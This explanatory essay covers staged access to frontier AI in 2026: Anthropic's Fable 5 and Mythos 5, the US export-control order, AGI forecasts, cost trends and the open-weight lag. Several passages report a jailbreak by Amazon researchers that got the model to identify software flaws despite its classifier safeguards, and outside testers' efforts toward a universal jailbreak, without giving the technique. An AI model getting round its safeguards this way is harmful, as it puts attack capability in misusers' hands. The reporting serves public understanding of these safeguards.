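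By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws was now easier than checking, reporting and repairing them, and the partners were struggling to keep up. Anthropic expanded the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

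That made roughly 200 organisations, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The trial's reach extended beyond its partners, because many of them maintain software that others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Even so, a town hospital that wrote some of its own software had to wait for access.

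The public got a version of the technology on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for attempts to copy the model and for requests about hacking or most of biology and chemistry. When they detect one, an older model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

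Anthropic had in effect divided the model by subject. In June, a novelist or an accountant could use nearly all of its abilities, while a biologist without special permission got the older model's answers to most questions about her field. Businesses also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, though the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

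### The order of 12 June

Fable was available for three days. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its Glasswing partners, found a way to make the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

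At one o'clock on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed shortly after five. Anthropic now needed a licence to make either model available to any foreign national, including those it employed, or to any user abroad. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had cut off everyone.

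The government imposed the export controls because officials believed that the jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had dismissed it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials told Axios that they wanted to harden the government's systems before anyone released a model at the level of Mythos.

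Officials also distrusted the way Anthropic chose its partners. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. An Anthropic source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in its talks with the White House about the jailbreak.

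In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the danger. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no AI company can prevent every jailbreak. It said that if one such discovery justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and that the government had not objected.

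Anthropic later tested these claims and reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

Anthropic has the better case on the jailbreak, because it described its tests and the government published no evidence. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product and chose which expert saw the report. The government's complaint about the partner list is stronger. A government that approves 111 users of a tool that can break into banks has good reason to object when the company adds 50 more without asking. Restricting Mythos alone would have addressed that complaint without taking Fable away from the public.

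### Nationality and the law

The order covered people who were neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, wherever they were. It applied to a Canadian engineer in Toronto and to one working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. It did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products in China, so for the public version the new rule mainly affected people Anthropic had been willing to serve.

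The letter relied on American export law rather than a law about AI. Export law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often done this to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

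Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, although his order covered foreigners from everywhere. He also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Neither answers the question in the title of Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the foreigner has to receive the technology, and someone who uses Fable receives answers without receiving the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

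The government's best reply is probably that users could copy the model by distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of it. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover that version. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later without settling the question.

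The order also conflicted with the president's own policy. On 2 June he had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That executive order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence.

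### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5, starting with a list of approved organisations. Their staff could use it, including foreign employees, as could Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable remained under the original restrictions.

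The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for nearly three weeks. People without special permission had waited twelve weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview for lasting access to a model of its class.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon found, and it does so in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

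OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. It limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and Altman said this was not quite the process he considered optimal. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

The public still did not have everything the first partners had received in April. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access to its hacking tools, for which security professionals had to apply and qualify. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5.1 also went only to a small set of vetted organisations. Ordinary customers could buy *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later version of the public model.

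### A pause in November and a secret in December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No government had ordered the pause, and he said no incident had prompted it. He gave no end date. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

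Anthropic could still pull further ahead by using the withheld models in its own research. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make AI more capable. That is short compared with the months the public may wait, but it is an unusual concession because the company gives up some of its head start.

In early December Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, were restricting access to research findings as well as to models. They had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

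*The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency wanted the companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their statement. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from a weakness that stayed secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

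Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was with Fable, because a description of a broken code can be enough to attack it, and replacing a widely used code takes years. But outsiders can't check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat, or tell whether anyone is using the time to prepare.

### Power in the meantime

Whoever controls staged access has power over everyone still waiting for it. In April Anthropic decided which organisations would get the strongest hacking tool in the world, and it chose some of the largest companies in America. Its own experts reported that Mythos 5 made parts of their drug-design work about ten times faster, while Fable was sending most outside biologists to an older model. These decisions may all have been sensible, but the people affected had no vote on them and no right to appeal.

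In June the power moved to a government department. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would be afraid to defy the White House. Anthropic had defied it earlier in the year by refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, Martin (2026) called the June order the second major action against the company within months.

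Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, and Amazon's warning gives the government a plausible separate motive. But whatever officials intended, a company that could lose its main product in an afternoon has a strong reason to agree the next time a government asks for help with surveillance. Staged access could therefore weaken one of the few organisations able to refuse such requests.

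Either the company or the government can stop a release, and nobody else can require one. The government stopped Fable in June against Anthropic's wishes, and Anthropic paused its own releases in November without a government order. Competitors put some pressure on a company to release, since customers can go elsewhere, but a government can restrict competitors too, as it did with GPT-5.6. How long a capability stays restricted in practice therefore depends partly on how soon open-weight models match it.

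Wider ownership would have changed little. Anthropic moved closer to Bostrom's model when it sold shares to the public in November. A Canadian pension fund can now own part of the company, but its shares would not let it overturn an export order. If foreign governments had held Bostrom's keys in June, they could have threatened to switch off the data centres, but doing so would have deprived everyone of the models those governments wanted back.

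### Rules, evaluators and the bills in Congress

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. In June, such a law might have required the Commerce Department to give its reasons, hear Anthropic's reply and treat other companies' models the same way. It could also have allowed a short emergency suspension, because an attack could happen before a hearing was held.

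A fair process also needs a way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. The draft is a reasonable start, but Anthropic and its partners sell the models whose jailbreaks it would score, or have a stake in the companies that do.

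Outside evaluators could provide the missing independence if they had full access to the models and answered to neither side. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. But the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, so its experts would have to contradict their own secretary to call a ban unjustified. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who joined each stage and publish its reasons.

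Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. None is law, but each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
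- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would give the government clearer authority to stop a release than it had in June, but a power to block does not oblige anyone to widen access later. For staged access to end in public access, a law would also need to put a time limit on each restriction and require the regulator to show that the danger remained before renewing it. Since the regulator would sit in the department that issued the June order, companies and users would need to be able to appeal to a court or another independent body.

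A delay for approval would do the least damage before release, because customers would not build their work around a model that was then withdrawn. It would also extend the period when only the developer has access to the model. Evaluators inside the company could monitor how the developer used the model during that time, but an office that only approved public releases could not.

Congress may not act in time. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos by June 2027, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

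## When AGI will exist and be affordable

Measures that start in mid-2028 could come years early or already too late, depending on whose AGI forecast is right. Most forecasters try to predict when the first AGI will exist, even if its developer keeps it private and running it costs far more than employing the people it could replace. Few predict when an ordinary person could afford one.

### Forecasts of an AGI on sale

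The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer than most. It regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, think-tank researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

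Meeting the first condition takes more than doing nearly all desk work as well as skilled people. A system that matched good accountants, lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre diplomat would not meet it. The second condition is fairly lenient. An employer who can hire a bookkeeper for $40 an hour would not pay $200 an hour for an AGI, though a hospital with no specialist on duty might.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Because the question asked when panellists would agree, these dates include any delay between the system being built and most of the panel accepting that it qualifies.

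The dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives rough overall odds of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The odds therefore reach 50% somewhere in the late 2050s, so 2050 is too early a reading of the experts' answers.

Combining medians in this way is only approximate, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI this century at 50%, 80% and 99%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes at all, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each panellist's own two answers gives 25%, 16% and 89%, with a median of 25%. The shortcut works well if the experts most confident of AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely but is not certain.

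The Forecasting Research Institute has since published LEAP's ninth wave, about dangers, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and its tenth, about benefits, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The AGI dates above are from the spring, before AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Forecasts of the first system inside a company

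The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence within a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives the group's forecasts. The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and is what the group means by AGI. Superintelligence comes after that. A company could reach all of these milestones without making the system affordable or letting anyone outside use it.

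The group has three ways of dating the Automated Coder:

- **Time horizon.** The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model becomes unreliable at it. Forecasters can extend this trend, but nobody knows how long the tasks must be before a company no longer needs engineers. In the spring Kokotajlo cut his own estimate from three years of work to one, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).
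- **Revenue.** The leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points that its models gained on an index of AI capability. The forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and work out when revenue will get there.
- **Coding uplift.** This is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The group trusts this method most.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers now work twice as fast, an uplift of 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. In the group's full model, the doublings speed up as coding nears complete automation.

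Present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, though they may well be exaggerating. The same calculation gives a date of about May 2029 starting from 1.2 and about September 2027 starting from 4, so even this large disagreement changes the date by less than two years. The assumption of steady doubling matters more, because if the trend stalled, the forecast would be wrong from any starting point.

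All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs to each, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that these people may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, each forecaster gave these dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
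|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland sets his dates later than the model's output to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He and Kokotajlo also put different numbers into the model. Lifland wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest remaining difference is probably intuition: Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents points to 2027 or perhaps 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer. Lifland sees a one in ten chance that full automation of coding will take more than 40 years.

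For each of these dates, the forecasters assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or voluntary pauses. If such a slowdown delayed the Automated Coder to 2035, their forecasts would not be wrong.

In November the group moved its dates much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The group also expects that, probably during 2027, there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would choose it on its own over the best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was a new METR estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic. They published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They want an industry-wide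 pause, and early dates strengthen the case for one.

These forecasts change often. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was around 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At the start of 2026 he expected even the Automated Coder only in late 2029, and by August he had moved that date forward by two years. Such large revisions within months may reflect close attention to the evidence, but they make the exact month a poor basis for planning.

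OpenAI's March 2028 date refers to when AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, not to when AGI will exist. Altman and Pachocki expect the AI to work "in tandem with our own researchers", so OpenAI could meet that goal while still needing hundreds of human scientists. In the same plan, they expect that AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years.

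As of spring 2026, the combined forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was August 2032, based on predictions from about 1,800 people. The forecast is for when someone will devise, test and publicly announce such a system. A developer could do that with a demonstration, long before it had a product to sell.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The AI Futures forecasters give roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a one in five chance by 2039. Different definitions explain only a little of this gap. Suppose a company has Top-Expert-Dominating AI in December 2027 that costs 50 times as much as human labour, tests it for six months and then releases it. If costs keep falling as fast as they have recently, the system would meet LEAP's price limit by mid-2029, and experts might need another year to agree that it counted. That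 would put LEAP's date in 2030, about twenty years before the panel's median.

A slowdown could explain more of the twenty-year gap. LEAP's panellists had to allow for regulation, war and other possible delays to AGI, while the AI Futures forecasters assumed there would be none. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI have mostly been right about technology but much less often about politics, which now matters more. Anthropic's six-week delay in November and the bills in Congress fit that view. But six weeks is very little compared with twenty years. A slowdown would explain most of the gap only if governments held AI back for a decade or longer and kept other countries from going ahead.

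Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about the technology. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI to take over AI research and speed up the remaining progress. Someone who doubts that would expect progress to continue at roughly its recent pace and then stall on the hardest jobs.

LEAP's experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So the median of 2050 summarizes the forecasts of people with very different expectations, most of whom are unsure of their own answers.

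### How forecasts have compared with events

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of AGI forecasts, but forecasters have also predicted many smaller steps. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 60%. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% and the most pessimistic quarter 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

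Less than 15 months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

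The early date does not by itself prove the experts wrong, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes some chance of an earlier date. But if the chance had been equal in every year, 60% by 2040 would have meant only about 7% by November 2026. Other AI researchers had expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

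Todd compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

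Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and other comparisons show smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Their largest error was on a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. These errors are modest, but the larger ones again come from underestimating progress.

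The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%. The group was grading its own work, and it concedes that some of the scenario's political predictions failed, such as China merging its AI projects by mid-2026. Even so, a scenario that many readers would have found extreme has been closer to events than the cautious forecasts.

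LEAP's members now expect slightly faster progress than they did before. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in 2025, and again nine months later, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

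This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does. How much sooner is harder to say, because AI has beaten forecasts by the widest margin in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds and a developer can train on millions of checked attempts. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation, including those with the slowest feedback. A head teacher, for example, may not learn for years whether she was right to replace a failing colleague. Todd notes that most forecasters also expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. So 2050 looks late for an AI that can do most desk work, but less clearly late for one that outperforms all but the best professionals at every desk job.

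### From five times a worker's cost to one-twentieth

Once someone sells an AGI, its price will decide who can use it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly AI of a fixed ability gets cheaper in *The Price of Progress*. They calculated what it cost each model to complete a test by multiplying the number of tokens (pieces of text) it needed by the price per token, because a model that reasons at length can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then compared models that had similar scores between April 2024 and October 2025.

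The cost of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year among the models with the best performance for their price. Earlier research reported that prices fell by a factor of up to 1,000 a year for some levels of performance, partly because it measured only the price per token.

Suppose an AGI's price is exactly at LEAP's limit. If a worker costs $40 an hour, the AGI costs $200 for the same work. To reach one-twentieth of the worker's cost, or $2, the AGI's price must fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of *f* every year, this takes log 100 ÷ log *f* years, which is 2 years when *f* is 10 and 2.9 years when *f* is 5. Gundlach and colleagues also found faster and slower rates, depending on what they measured.

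| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Years from $200 to $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 times | Models with the highest scores on a science test | 1.3 |
| 10 times | Upper end of the main estimate | 2.0 |
| 5 times | Lower end of the main estimate | 2.9 |
| 3 times | Better algorithms alone | 4.2 |
| 1.7 times | Models with the lowest scores on the same test | 8.7 |

A person who wanted 20 hours of AGI work a month for $20 would need the price to halve again, to $1 an hour. Under the main estimates, that would take another four or five months.

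A delay of two or three years between AGI first meeting the price limit and most people being able to afford it would roughly double the wait from now if AGI meets the limit in 2029. If AGI meets it around 2050, the delay would be small compared with the decades of uncertainty in that date. During the delay, a bank could pay $200 an hour for work that no human expert could do as well, but most of its customers could not afford to.

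### What could keep AGI expensive

Prices are falling for a fixed level of ability, but people often want the best. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a test had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Running the OpenAI model that achieved a record score on one set of puzzles reportedly cost $3,000. A tenant who needs only the first AGI's legal skills will benefit from falling prices. But if her landlord buys the newest system each year, she may have to spend as much as ever to keep up.

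Prices have also fallen for reasons that may not last. Better algorithms account for a factor of about three a year, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition. Among models of middling ability, the price of closed models dropped suddenly without a matching drop in open-weight ones, which suggests that competition between sellers caused it. But companies can cut their profit margins only so far, and if only one or two of them sold AGI, they could charge slightly less than a human worker costs and keep the savings.

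A shortage of chips could have the same effect even with many sellers. If an AGI can do $40-an-hour work using $2 of computing an hour, employers would pay up to $40 an hour for it, and at first there would be far more such work than chips to do it. Employers would bid against one another for computing time, which would keep the price near the human wage until suppliers built enough data centres or wages fell.

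The evidence is weakest for the kind of work an AGI would mostly do. For programming, Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 prices from 19 models, too few to establish that costs had fallen at all. They did not include newer tests in which an AI works through a long task by itself, and they note that these tests are becoming extremely expensive. A worker's month involves many such tasks. Applying the price trend to AGI therefore assumes that months of unsupervised work will get cheaper as quickly as answering exam questions has.

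But AGI could also make itself cheaper. Much of finding better algorithms and designing better chips is desk work, which AGI could do by definition. If AGI tripled the pace of algorithmic improvement, each year would bring three threefold gains instead of one. Better algorithms alone would then cut costs 27-fold a year, and the fall from $200 to $2 would take about 17 months.

### Personal agents on sale in 2026

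No company sells an AGI yet, but people can already rent an AI agent that acts for them. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. A week after the December expansion, OpenAI gave the agents of Pro and Business customers their own email addresses, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A customer can forward a contract for review, or copy the agent into a conversation to arrange a meeting.

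Meta offers a competing vision with its agent, Muse. Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is quick, but it is only a few per cent of the two countries' population, and people with accounts may not use Muse regularly.

These agents fall well short of AGI, but the companies have already solved some of the practical problems of giving people access to it. They have millions of users, a way to charge them, and permission to act in their accounts. OpenAI could offer any AGI it develops through people's existing subscriptions. How much a subscriber could do with it would depend on the price of running it. At $200 an hour, a $20 monthly subscription would buy six minutes of work, and at $2 an hour it would buy ten hours.

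## How long the strongest AI takes to reach everyone

A person can use an AGI as soon as a company offers it at a price she can afford. If she wants a copy that nobody can withdraw, she has to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. Open-weight models have usually been several months behind the best closed ones. She will probably have to wait even longer for one that runs on her own computer.

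### How to measure a lag

To measure the frontier lag, researchers take the best open-weight model on a given day and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time since that closed model came out. Researchers can also measure the gap in points between the best open and closed models on the same day. These invented scores show how the lag and the gap can differ.

| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
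|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 80 |
| April | 110 | 90 |
| July | 120 | 100 |
| October | 150 | 110 |

In July the open model scores 100, which a closed model reached in January, so the lag is six months and the gap is 20 points. In October the open model scores 110, which a closed model reached in April. The lag is still six months, but the gap has doubled to 40 points because closed models improved faster over the summer.

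A hospital needs to know the lag to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a hacking tool as good as today's best. The gap in capability matters more to a tenant using an open model in a dispute with a landlord who has the newest closed one.

A lag measured today describes how quickly open models caught up with older closed ones, so it cannot be used to determine when they will match the current best. In this example, nobody in October knows when an open model will score 150. If the six-month pattern holds, one will do so in April, but the jump from 120 to 150 may have come from a new method that other developers will need years to work out.

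The lag also depends on the day it is measured. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that this model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

### General ability

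In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for the first five months of that year.

The four-month figure relies on a lenient standard for when an open model has caught up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

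The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The best closed model was ahead by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

How an analysis treats near-ties can even determine whether it shows a lag. When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Epoch rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raschka, who uses a different index and makes no allowance for near-ties, puts the same model 71 days behind.

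In Raschka's figures for other important releases, the lag has not steadily shrunk. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind closed models when it came out in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Open models have therefore stayed roughly two to six months behind at release through two years in which AI improved greatly, and they have not caught up for long.

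### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

Developers can tune a model to a test whose questions are public, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions and answers end up in the training data. Around mid-2026, open models were 4–6 months behind closed ones on nine public tests but 8–10 months behind on eight private tests. Each lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so.

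The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. Epoch also warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of four months may be too low. The higher figure may also be wrong, because people who run private tests often run Chinese models on an outside company's servers to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests were also not completely private. But both problems would have to be large to remove a difference of about four months.

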